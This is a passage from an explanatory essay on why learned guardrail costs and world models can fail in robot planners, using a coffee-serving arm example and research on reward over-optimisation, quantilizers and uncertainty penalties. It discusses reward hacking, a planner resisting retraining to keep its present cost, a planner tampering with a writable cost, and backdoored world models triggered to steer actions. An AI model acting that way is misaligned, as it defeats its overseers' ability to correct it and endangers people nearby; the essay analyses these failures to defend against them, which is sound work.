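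LeCun's design is less exposed to this than one that relies on a critic alone, because its intrinsic cost also scores predicted states. If a predicted collision falls within the planning horizon, the guardrail gives it a high cost even if the arm has never touched anyone. Engineers can extend this protection by training the critic on imagined collisions. This requires someone to choose which collisions to imagine, and a world model that represents them well enough for the guardrail to give them a high cost.

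### How a frozen guardrail changes its meaning

Even if nobody tampers with anything, a guardrail with fixed weights can stop working because continued training changes what the latent states represent.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one world model might represent 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). For the coffee arm, the fact could be that a forearm lies in the path, and the guardrail cost could be 200 times the first number.

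| Situation | Latent state before retraining | Guardrail cost | Latent state after retraining | Guardrail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm probably in the path | (0.9, 0.1) | 180 | (0.1, 0.9) | 20 |
| Path probably clear | (0.1, 0.9) | 20 | (0.9, 0.1) | 180 |

After retraining, the same guardrail steers the arm towards the person, even though the world model may be as accurate as before. A JEPA is trained on how closely its predicted latent state matches the encoded one, and that match stays just as close if the encoder and the predictor both swap the two numbers.

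A complete swap is more likely when engineers train a new model from scratch than when they continue training an old one. Gradual drift is harder to notice. Suppose the original guardrail adds a cost of 50 when a forearm is 15 centimetres from the cup. If the latent state shifts until the distance detector reads 22 centimetres, the guardrail adds no cost, even though the forearm is still 15 centimetres away.

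Drift can also give a planner a reason to resist learning. If it expects a retrained world model to make the fixed cost favour different actions, it can preserve the old model to keep its later behaviour in line with its present cost. Everitt and colleagues show that a planner can also avoid this incentive by choosing as if its present world model will govern all its later actions, but the guardrail would still evaluate the new latent states incorrectly.

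### Keeping the meaning stable

Freezing the encoder is the simplest remedy. The predictor can keep learning, but if the encoder can't distinguish a forearm in a thick glove from a cushion, training the predictor further won't help.

Leventov also proposes letting the upper levels of the world model change very slowly, so that the guardrails can keep up. In the discussion below Byrnes's critique, he argues that even an immutable module learns, in a sense, whenever engineers release a new version, and that a new version every six months may be too fast. A robot whose world model changes this slowly at the upper levels could work for years with outdated high-level concepts.

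Engineers could also re-test the guardrail after every update. They would use the updated model to encode recordings of forearms at known distances, then compare the guardrail's costs with the correct ones. This would catch the swap and the 22-centimetre reading, but the test would only find errors for hazards in the recordings. A formal proof about the guardrail would also have to be redone after each update. AdaJEPA updates its model after each chunk of actions, so if those updates changed the latent states that the guardrail uses, the arm would need a new test before every chunk, which is a demanding schedule.

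When a test fails, engineers have to discard the update or refit the guardrail to the new latent states. Refitting restores the guardrail's meaning by changing its weights, so someone must be able to write to the cost. If the planner can also get that write access, it could tamper with the cost, which LeCun wanted to rule out.

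## What goes wrong when the planner minimises a learned cost?

A learned safety cost can fail even if nobody tampers with it and its meaning never drifts. Suppose a network estimates how dangerous each path is for the person at the table. It slightly overestimates the danger of half the paths and slightly underestimates the rest, so its estimates are accurate on average. But the planner takes the path with the lowest estimated cost, which is more likely to be one whose danger the network underestimated.

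If the search goes far enough, the outcome that the learned cost stands in for stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or reward hacking. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Most of the research is on language models and uses rewards or scores instead of costs, so the search picks the candidate with the highest score.

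### Why the winner is overrated

Let V be the true value of a candidate plan and X the error in its score, so the plan's score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner draws 1,000 candidates and picks the one with the highest U.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring plan has an average score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error have equal variance, so on average half of that score, about 2.3, is the plan's true value and the other half is error. If the scores had no error, the planner would have found a plan worth 3.24 on average.

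Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal values and errors. When both have mean zero, it is

expected V, given a score of u = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, only a tenth of the winner's score is real.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. When errors are normally distributed, the planner overestimates the value of the candidate it chooses, but more search still helps. Searching a million candidates would raise the chosen candidate's true value from 2.3 to 3.4.

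### When a few errors are enormous

More search can stop helping if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the true values are still standard normal, but every error is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x².

| Candidates | Winner's true value, perfect score | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
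|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

Among 1,000 candidates, the largest heavy-tailed error is typically about 38, while the best plan is worth about 3. The planner's choice therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the error, and the chosen plan is barely better than one picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average true value of the candidates above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of those candidates rises without limit. Both results assume that error and value are independent, which the researchers think is probably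 false in practice.

Light tails are plausible when an error is the sum of many small, unrelated inaccuracies, or when the score has a limited range. Heavy tails are plausible when a single fault can produce a huge error, such as when a formula divides by a distance close to zero or a network extrapolates far beyond its training data. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. Scores for text written by a language model looked light-tailed, but one test on random strings was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models could still have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

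Two papers from October 2026 qualify this. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), more search can keep helping even when the scores are heavy-tailed, if the correct answers have the heavier tail. *Whether or Where?* (2026) covers rewards with a limited range and independent errors. With more search, results can keep improving, level off or return to the average, depending on the tail of the errors.

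### From chance errors to adversarial ones

So far, the planner has met errors only by chance. A planner that uses gradients can move towards them.

Suppose a latent state contains 10,000 numbers, and each unit of change in any of them adds an error of 0.01, up or down, to the learned cost. If every number shifts by one unit in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000, which is 1. Among 1,000 such random states, the largest underestimate of the cost is about 3.2. Gradient descent shifts each number in whichever direction lowers the learned cost, so the 10,000 errors add up to an underestimate of 100. Random sampling would in practice never find such a state. Researchers call these inputs adversarial, and a search can produce them without anyone intending an attack.

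The effect is limited because a planner can adjust only its actions. If a plan has 15 adjustable numbers, the same calculation gives an error √15, or about 3.9, times the typical one. The danger therefore grows with the number of values the planner can adjust, for instance when engineers lengthen its horizon or add joints. The cross-entropy method can also move towards errors, because it draws each round of candidates near the best ones from the previous round.

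Kwa and colleagues tested one of their reward models by using a gradient-guided search to find strings of text that it rated highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for a language model's ordinary output. The language model would produce that string with a probability of about e^−1340, so sampling would never have found it. But a score of 2.24 is not extreme, so the search did not find the enormous errors that would be catastrophic.

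### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest inference-time optimiser is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This resembles a single round of a sampling planner, without refinement.

The amount of selection is easy to calculate. Researchers measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of winners P and the base distribution Q from which the candidates came. This is the average of log(P/Q) over the winners, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. For best-of-n, it is

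KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the fraction of the base model's answers that a given answer outscores. The winner falls below a given u only if all n candidates do, which has probability u^n. The winner is therefore n × u^(n−1) times as likely as a random answer to have rank u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of this ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With a given number of samples, it is the same for any score without ties, whether accurate or useless, so it measures how strongly the system has selected but not how much it has gained.

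### How much search is too much?

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they selected answers by the proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

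As the selection grew stronger, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold score under best-of-n:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 after about 1,400 samples and is still 1.16 after 60,000. The fall is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

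Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so an engineer can't use their results to calculate how many labelled examples a learned cost needs.

Gao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, which needed a much larger divergence for the same gain, and the gold score peaked later. A divergence that is safe for one search method may therefore be unsafe for another. Independent normal errors alone cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because with only those errors the true value would have kept rising.

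Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, the true value has at most one turning point as the search grows. They call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it also allows the true value to rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise.

A small region of error can be enough to produce an early peak. Suppose a score ranks the bottom 95% of candidates correctly, so that a candidate better than half of the others is worth 0.5, but everything in its top 5% is actually worthless. The winner's expected value is then

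n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1)

This is 0.45 for one candidate, 0.62 for four, 0.32 for 20 and less than 0.01 for 100. The best number of candidates is four, even though the score is correct for 95% of candidates.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how the best number depends on the quality of the reward model. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they prove that the winner's true reward falls short of a good answer's by at most about

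C/n + ε × √n

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's own answers, and C describes how rare good answers are. If one answer in ten is good, C is 10. With ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1 for 10 samples, 0.2 for 100 and 1 again for 10,000. The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because it also contains more of the unusual answers that the reward model gets wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow with √n.

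### A learned safety filter under selection

A reward model usually measures quality rather than the danger that a guardrail has to detect. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a learned guardrail. The system draws n answers, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. The paper uses the term *safety hacking* for cases where the returned answer is unsafe despite passing the filter.

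If a fraction ε of all draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

For ε = 1%, this probability is 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500. The filter's average accuracy gives little protection, because the search needs to find only one of its mistakes.

In one experiment, a language model wrote 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard filtered the answers, a reward model picked the best of those that passed, and a separate classifier decided which answers were actually unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of picked answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the unsafe answers that had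 passed the filter.

The coffee arm is more likely to resemble the Beaver case. The straight path has a task cost of 90 and the detour has a task cost of 99, and the guardrail is meant to reverse that order. If the guardrail's network fails to detect the forearm on one variant of the straight path, that variant has a total cost of about 90 and the planner chooses it. An engineer needs a guardrail precisely when some unsafe plans are better for the task than the safe ones, so the planner will often choose an unsafe plan that the guardrail misses.

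### Stopping early

The most direct remedy is to search less. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate how much search gives the highest true score. In one test, they made a proxy misleading only for its top 5% of answers. A well-tuned method that picked a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked, achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n, starting from about 50 samples.

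The peak is hard to find, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to locate for an individual prompt. *Whether or Where?* uses candidates whose true quality is known to set a limit on the number of samples for each task, and reports gains on new data. In its tests, the errors that made more search harmful occurred mostly in code generation, so a limit that works for one task may be wrong for another.

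For a guardrail, the true score is the harm a plan would do. To find the peak, engineers would need examples of unsafe plans that the network scored as safe. Such examples are rare, and collecting them outside a simulator is dangerous.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits the harm even when no one knows where the errors are. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash.

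A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans that are usually acceptable, such as motions that people have demonstrated. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any harm that can't be negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

If the demonstrated motions burn someone once in 100,000 cups and q is 1%, the quantilizer burns someone at most once in 1,000 cups on average, however wrong the cost is. But it chooses somewhat worse plans. In the example with normal errors, its choice is worth 1.9 on average, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

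Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can return a harmful plan only if at least one of its n candidates is harmful, so its expected harm is at most n times that of the base distribution. Gradient descent has no such limit, and neither does the cross-entropy method after its first round, because their later candidates don't come from the base distribution.

The guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of the base distribution's rate, which may still be too high. An arm that carries 500 cups a day and burns someone once in 1,000 cups would injure a person every two days. Replanning weakens the guarantee further. If the arm quantilizes separately at each of three decisions with q = 1%, the limit for the whole motion rises from 100 to a million (100³) times the base rate. To keep the limit at 100 times, the arm would have to choose the whole motion at once, but then it would lose the ability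 to correct its course that makes model-predictive control useful.

### Pessimistic scores

Another approach is to lower a candidate's score when the scoring network is likely to be wrong about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. A planner minimises a cost, so it would add this penalty instead of subtracting it.

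The second network was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The method was then tested on GSM8K and on two problem sets not used in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, at its best number of samples | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward, 512 samples | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty, 512 samples | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
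| Penalty alone, 512 samples | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But most of the benefit came from choosing typical answers, since the penalty alone did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. Choosing typical answers works when they are usually right, which may not be true for a robot in an unfamiliar situation.

Huang and colleagues apply pessimism to the choice of answer instead of its score. Their method picks an answer at random, weighting each one by how far its reward exceeds a threshold. This limits how much more likely any answer can become, much as a quantilizer does, and they prove that the method's guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples grows. Pessimism is most useful when the reward model is poor. In a test on GSM8K with 8,192 samples and a weak reward model, plain best-of-n lowered accuracy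 by 5.6% compared with the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, plain best-of-n gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

It can't detect the unsafe answers that a filter has already let through. Wachi and colleagues tested a version of the method behind their safety filter. With the Beaver reward model, this version limited the rise in unsafe answers being selected, but with Skywork it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-n.

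### Ensembles of costs

Engineers can also train several cost networks and have the planner use the highest of their estimates. If each of five networks misses a forearm on 10% of dangerous paths and their mistakes are independent, all five miss it on 0.001% of those paths. But if all five learned from recordings without gloves, they may all miss a gloved forearm, and the planner can exploit that mistake as easily as it could with one network.

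Experiments on language models are consistent with this. According to the title of a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and others, cited by Huang and colleagues, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

### The cost of staying with familiar plans

Quantilizers and pessimistic scores both favour plans that resemble familiar ones. Many training methods for language models similarly penalise the KL divergence from a base model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

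With heavy-tailed errors, a small KL divergence gives little protection. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x², as before, about one plan in a million has an error above 1,000. Those errors average about 2,000, so a system that picks one of those plans 1% of the time and otherwise behaves normally raises its average score by about 20. Its KL divergence is less than 0.1, compared with 1.4 for best-of-10. Kwa and colleagues prove that the divergence can be made as small as one likes while the average score grows without limit and the true value doesn't improve.

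Stronger restrictions give better protection but exclude useful plans. Yu and colleagues object that the method of Huang and colleagues is too conservative because it can reject answers that are better than usual and only slightly unusual. This objection matters more for planners, since LeCun argues for them on the grounds that they can handle situations nobody has demonstrated. If only one familiar motion in a million would get the cup round a new obstacle, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to find it reliably, and its guarantee then allows up to a million times the base rate of harm.

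A familiar plan can also be more dangerous than an unfamiliar one. Suppose the person faints and slumps across the table, and the only safe move is to lift the cup straight up, which no one has ever recorded. A pessimistic planner may choose a familiar sideways swing instead.

Engineers could reduce this problem by applying the pessimism only to the guardrail. The arm could then make an unusual movement as long as the forearm detector was working in conditions like those it was trained in. But unusual movements tend to produce unusual camera views, so the two can't be separated completely.

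### From written answers to predicted states

The mathematics of selection applies to any search with an imperfect score, whether the candidates are paragraphs or arm movements. Wachi and colleagues note that their results also cover whole trajectories if the system draws them independently from a fixed policy. The proofs do not cover robot planners that refine their candidates or search a tree. The researchers suspect that such methods amplify a filter's errors more, but have not measured this.

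Unlike rewards, guardrail costs also can't fall below zero, so an error can underestimate a plan's guardrail cost by no more than its correct value. But the correct value is highest for the most dangerous plans, so the largest possible underestimates are for those plans.

An error in the learned cost affects which plan is chosen only if it differs between plans. If the detector misses the forearm in the current image, the learned cost may underestimate the danger of every path equally. This is an ordinary perception failure, and searching less won't fix it. If the detector loses the forearm only when the gripper blocks the camera's view, the planner can lower the estimated cost by choosing a path on which the gripper blocks the view. Replanning helps if the next image reveals the forearm while the robot arm still has time to stop.

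In the text experiments, the reward model also scores a complete answer, whereas a planner scores predicted states, which may be wrong. The effect sizes in those experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a robot would hurt someone. Engineers could measure that in a simulator by giving the planner more and more candidates and recording both the actual collisions and the predicted guardrail cost. If collisions rise while the predicted cost falls, the planner is over-optimising its guardrail.

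## What goes wrong when the planner relies on a learned world model?

A guardrail with the right formula and weight can still fail to stop the coffee arm from burning someone, because the planner applies it to predicted states, which can be wrong. In the original example, the straight path passes 5 centimetres from the person's forearm and has a total cost of 240, so the planner takes the detour, which has a total cost of 99. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the person will pull the forearm back, leaving a gap of 25 centimetres. The guardrail correctly assigns no cost to that prediction, so the straight path's total falls to 90 and the planner chooses it over the detour.

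The straight path beats the detour only if its guardrail cost is below 9, so the model's error does harm only if it overestimates the clearance by more than 14 centimetres. But the more variants of the straight path the planner tries, the more likely it is to find one where the model makes an error that large, just as a longer search finds more of a safety filter's mistakes.

Researchers call this *model exploitation*. It resembles the over-optimisation of a learned cost, but the error is in the predicted future instead of the score. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers were already writing in the 1990s about controllers exploiting a model's uncertain regions, and the phrase "model exploitation" became common after 2018. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls it "planner overfitting".

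*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes a task of swinging a ball into a cup, in which a common failure was a plan that sent the ball through the bottom of the cup. The paper found that the planner's exploitation of the model was worst near abrupt changes in the dynamics. A collision with a person is also an abrupt change, so a world model may be least reliable in the situations that a guardrail is meant to prevent.

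### Can a nearly accurate model avoid the problem?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that if the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless its ranking matches the environment's exactly, or either the model or the environment rates all policies the same. This holds even among policies that are close to the best possible.

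Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a system can plan without a large one. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the true ones, for any state and action. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reversal counts only if the model and reality each prefer their own favourite by more than ε. The safe horizon is then

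H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With ε = 1 (one step's full reward) and δ = 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A model that is 100 times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps. These are effective horizons, in which later rewards gradually count for less. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, so it does not directly apply to a robot arm that moves continuously.

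### How small errors grow over a rollout

An early error in a rollout affects every later prediction. Let e be the largest error the model can make in a single step. Let L be the largest factor by which the environment can magnify a difference between two states in one step, if the same action follows both. At each step, the existing error grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most e. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that after H steps the total error is at most

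e + eL + eL² + … + eL^(H−1) = e(L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

When L is 1, the limit is e × H. With e = 0.01, L = 1.2 and H = 20, the limit is about 1.9. If one unit is 10 centimetres, an error of 1 millimetre per step can grow to 19 centimetres, nearly the whole 20-centimetre safety margin.

| Steps predicted | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 5 | 3 mm | 5 mm | 7 mm |
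| 10 | 4 mm | 10 mm | 26 mm |
| 20 | 5 mm | 20 mm | 187 mm |

When L is below 1, differences shrink, as when balls released at different points in a bowl all settle at the bottom. When L is above 1, they grow, as when a few millimetres decide whether a cup balanced on the edge of a table falls. This can also happen with people, since a slight difference in when someone notices the arm may decide whether they move away. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same three patterns when L describes the learned model instead of the environment.

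The formula gives an upper limit, and actual errors are often smaller. But the proof requires the one-step error to stay within e in every state the rollout visits, including wrongly predicted ones. Engineers usually measure a model's average error on recorded data, and a planner can move the rollout into states the recordings do not cover. If the one-step error there is ten times larger, the limit is also ten times larger.

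*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* slows the growth of prediction error by predicting several steps at once instead of feeding each prediction back into the model. The error still rose with the horizon. Performance was best at horizons of two and four steps and fell at five.

### Why replanning helps but is not enough

Model-predictive control limits this growth in error by replacing the predicted state with a new observation after each action. If the camera gives an accurate picture, the next rollout starts with no accumulated error. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only a small gap between predicted and actual rewards on a task where a two-link pendulum must swing upright. The paper suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step were probably responsible.

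Replanning corrects the starting point of a prediction, but the planner still chooses its next action based on the whole predicted sequence. If the model predicts that the forearm will be gone in ten steps, the robot arm sets off along the straight path now. When a later image shows that the forearm has not moved, the robot arm can still avoid it if there is time to stop, which there may not be at higher speeds.

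A persistent error in the world model also recurs each time the planner replans. Suppose a robot's model has learned from recordings of cushions and predicts that a person's forearm in a thick sleeve will slide out of the way. Each new image accurately shows the robot's arm closer to the sleeve, but each new rollout still predicts that the sleeve is about to move, until the robot's arm makes contact.

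### Following a hazard from the camera to the arm

The survey *Towards Safe World Models*, by Wang and colleagues, divides a system that plans with a learned world model into six stages: observation, internal state, prediction, planning, action and feedback. Its opening example is a robot approaching an obstacle it can't see. The same sequence can occur with the coffee arm.

The gripper blocks the camera's view of the forearm, and the latent state, which summarises recent images, no longer encodes where the forearm was. The world model predicts a clear path from that state, the guardrail does not penalise the path, and the planner selects it. The motors respond a fraction of a second late, leaving the arm no time to stop. The prediction may be exactly right given the latent state, in which case a better prediction network would not have helped.

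The feedback stage can make the error permanent. Suppose an emergency stop halts the arm just before contact, and the log records the planner's command and the harmless result. If engineers retrain the world model on that log, it learns that moving towards a forearm is harmless. The survey recommends distinguishing the proposed action from the one the robot carried out.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two situations can be identical for predicting reward but require different actions to keep someone safe. For example, a state that records only the positions of the cup and the saucer is enough to predict when the delivery will finish, but a guardrail can't use it to calculate the distance to someone's forearm.

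The risk that a world model leaves out information a guardrail needs is greatest for models that learn only what helps with the task, such as the game-playing program MuZero. A JEPA learns from a broader objective, but it also discards details that are hard to predict, which may include a hand that rarely moves and then suddenly reaches out. Engineers can test for this by training a separate network to recover the forearm's position from the latent state. If the network fails, no guardrail based on that state can work reliably.

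Average prediction error is a poor guide to which failures matter. Wang and colleagues propose to look for *decision-critical errors*, which change a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks first. In the coffee example, the detour still ranks first if the model overestimates the clearance by 10 centimetres, but not if it overestimates it by 15, so only the larger error is decision-critical. Their survey covers 163 works, but they found few direct tests that trace a lasting error in a system's memory to harm in operation.

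### Longer searches can make plans worse

In a maze task, Agrawal and colleagues found that the gradient planner lowered its predicted cost without getting much closer to the real goal. The sampling-based cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between prediction and result, and they concluded that sampling appeared more robust to model error.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) show in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that this is not generally true. They ran the cross-entropy method with several published world models and executed the current plan in a simulator after every round of search, not just the last. The models included LeWM, a JEPA that LeCun helped to develop, and DINO-WM, which predicts the features that an existing vision network extracts from images.

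In a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door into another room. With DINO-WM as the world model, the planner's success rate on 148 problems rose to 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, because the search had replaced the working plan with one that had a lower predicted cost.

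The researchers traced the problem to a fault in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the position labels recorded only one. The model learned both, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner exploited the contradiction by choosing overly large actions. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected labels, success rose to 82%.

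Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven later failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six lost at most 8%, so long searches are not always harmful. Replanning recovered some of these losses, for example raising success from 64% to 70% on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

None of these tests included a guardrail, and a failure meant only that the agent missed its goal. The results are still relevant to safety, because a guardrail would have had to score the same mistaken predictions. Success after replanning is also a lenient measure, because an agent that hits a wall and then finds the door counts as successful. A robot arm that hit a person and then delivered the coffee would also count as successful, even though it was unsafe.

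### Attacks on the world model

The errors described so far are unintentional, but an attacker can also create them, either by altering what the system observes or by tampering with the world model before it is installed.

*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) tested four world models by attacking them with altered images. All four were vulnerable, and the attacks also affected the systems that planned with them. The attacks generally assumed full access to the model, which an outsider may not have, although anyone can download an open-source model. The paper concludes that protecting the encoder is central to defending the rest of the system.

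A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the system encounters a trigger, such as a particular object in view. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes a backdoor for LeWM that leaves the planner unchanged. When the trigger appears, the compromised model changes the predicted costs so that the search selects the attacker's preferred action. The attacker also trains the model to keep its ordinary predictions accurate. In a related attack, BadDreamer, Wang and colleagues used tampered training data to teach a video model to leave a visible rider out of its forecast. They measured the effect on planned driving routes but did not drive them.

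An engineer could read all the guardrail code without finding a fault in the world model's weights, and accuracy tests may miss it too. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately changed the last layer of a model used to balance a pole on a cart. Control became much worse, even though the model still fit its test data about as well as before.

An attack on a world model's predictions matters only if the system uses them. According to the survey, corrupting these predictions had little effect on one robot system that mostly reacted to current observations. A run-time planner uses predictions for every decision, so its designers have more reason to check where the model and its training data came from.

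### Training the model for the planner

If a planner exploits states that the model has never seen, an obvious remedy is to add those states to the training data. Engineers run the planner, record the actual outcomes of its plans, and retrain the model on them. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends collecting new real-world data wherever the planner has exploited the model.

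Agrawal and colleagues tested this remedy with gradient planning. They also tried adversarial training, in which they slightly shifted recorded actions and latent states in whichever direction most increased the model's prediction error, then trained the model to predict correctly from the shifted inputs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with replanning. PushT involves pushing a T-shaped block into position.

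| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

Training on the planner's own plans made no difference on two of the three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the main cause was a predicted cost that varied too erratically with the actions, rather than missing data. They think gradient descent got stuck in the false low points this created. Adversarial training smoothed the predicted cost and raised success on Reacher, a task in which a jointed arm reaches for a target, by 34 percentage points, to 76%.

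Training a guardrail on the planner's own plans is also difficult because the most useful examples would be plans that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. Someone has to carry out those plans to record their real consequences. The plans can be run in a simulator instead, if it represents people accurately. Adversarial training needs no simulator, but its small shifts may not resemble the errors that matter, such as the model omitting a forearm entirely.

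### Penalising uncertain predictions

Instead of correcting the model, engineers can discourage the planner from relying on it where it is likely to be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed a widely used version of this for training policies from recorded data. In terms of cost, the system minimises

C(s, a) + λ × u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how much it counts.

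Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the straight path is clear, so the totals before accounting for uncertainty are 90 for the straight path, 99 for the detour and 270 for staying put. The uncertainties are 10, 2 and 0, respectively. With λ = 1, adding λ times the uncertainty gives totals of 100, 101 and 270, and the arm still takes the straight path. With λ = 2, the totals are 110, 103 and 270, and it takes the detour. With λ = 100, they are 1,090, 299 and 270, and the arm never moves.

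Yu and colleagues prove that the true expected cost can't exceed the penalised prediction if u is never smaller than the model's actual error and λ is large enough. The required λ grows with how far ahead the system looks. In practice, they estimate u from the spread of the model's predictions. This estimate may be too small, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. They report that the method substantially outperformed earlier ones on standard tests.

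The choice of λ matters as much on real robots as in the coffee example. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot from recorded data. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high predicted rewards by exploiting the model's errors. At 2.0 or more, the policy became too cautious. The best value tested was 1.0.

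Engineers often measure uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models, and penalise plans where the models' predictions disagree. Tian and colleagues compared an ensemble of five models with several other remedies on the Wall task.

| Remedy | Success after the full search |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Three times as many candidates per round | 45% |
| Limiting actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
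| Stopping the search early | 56% |
| Penalising disagreement in an ensemble | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correcting the training labels | 82% |

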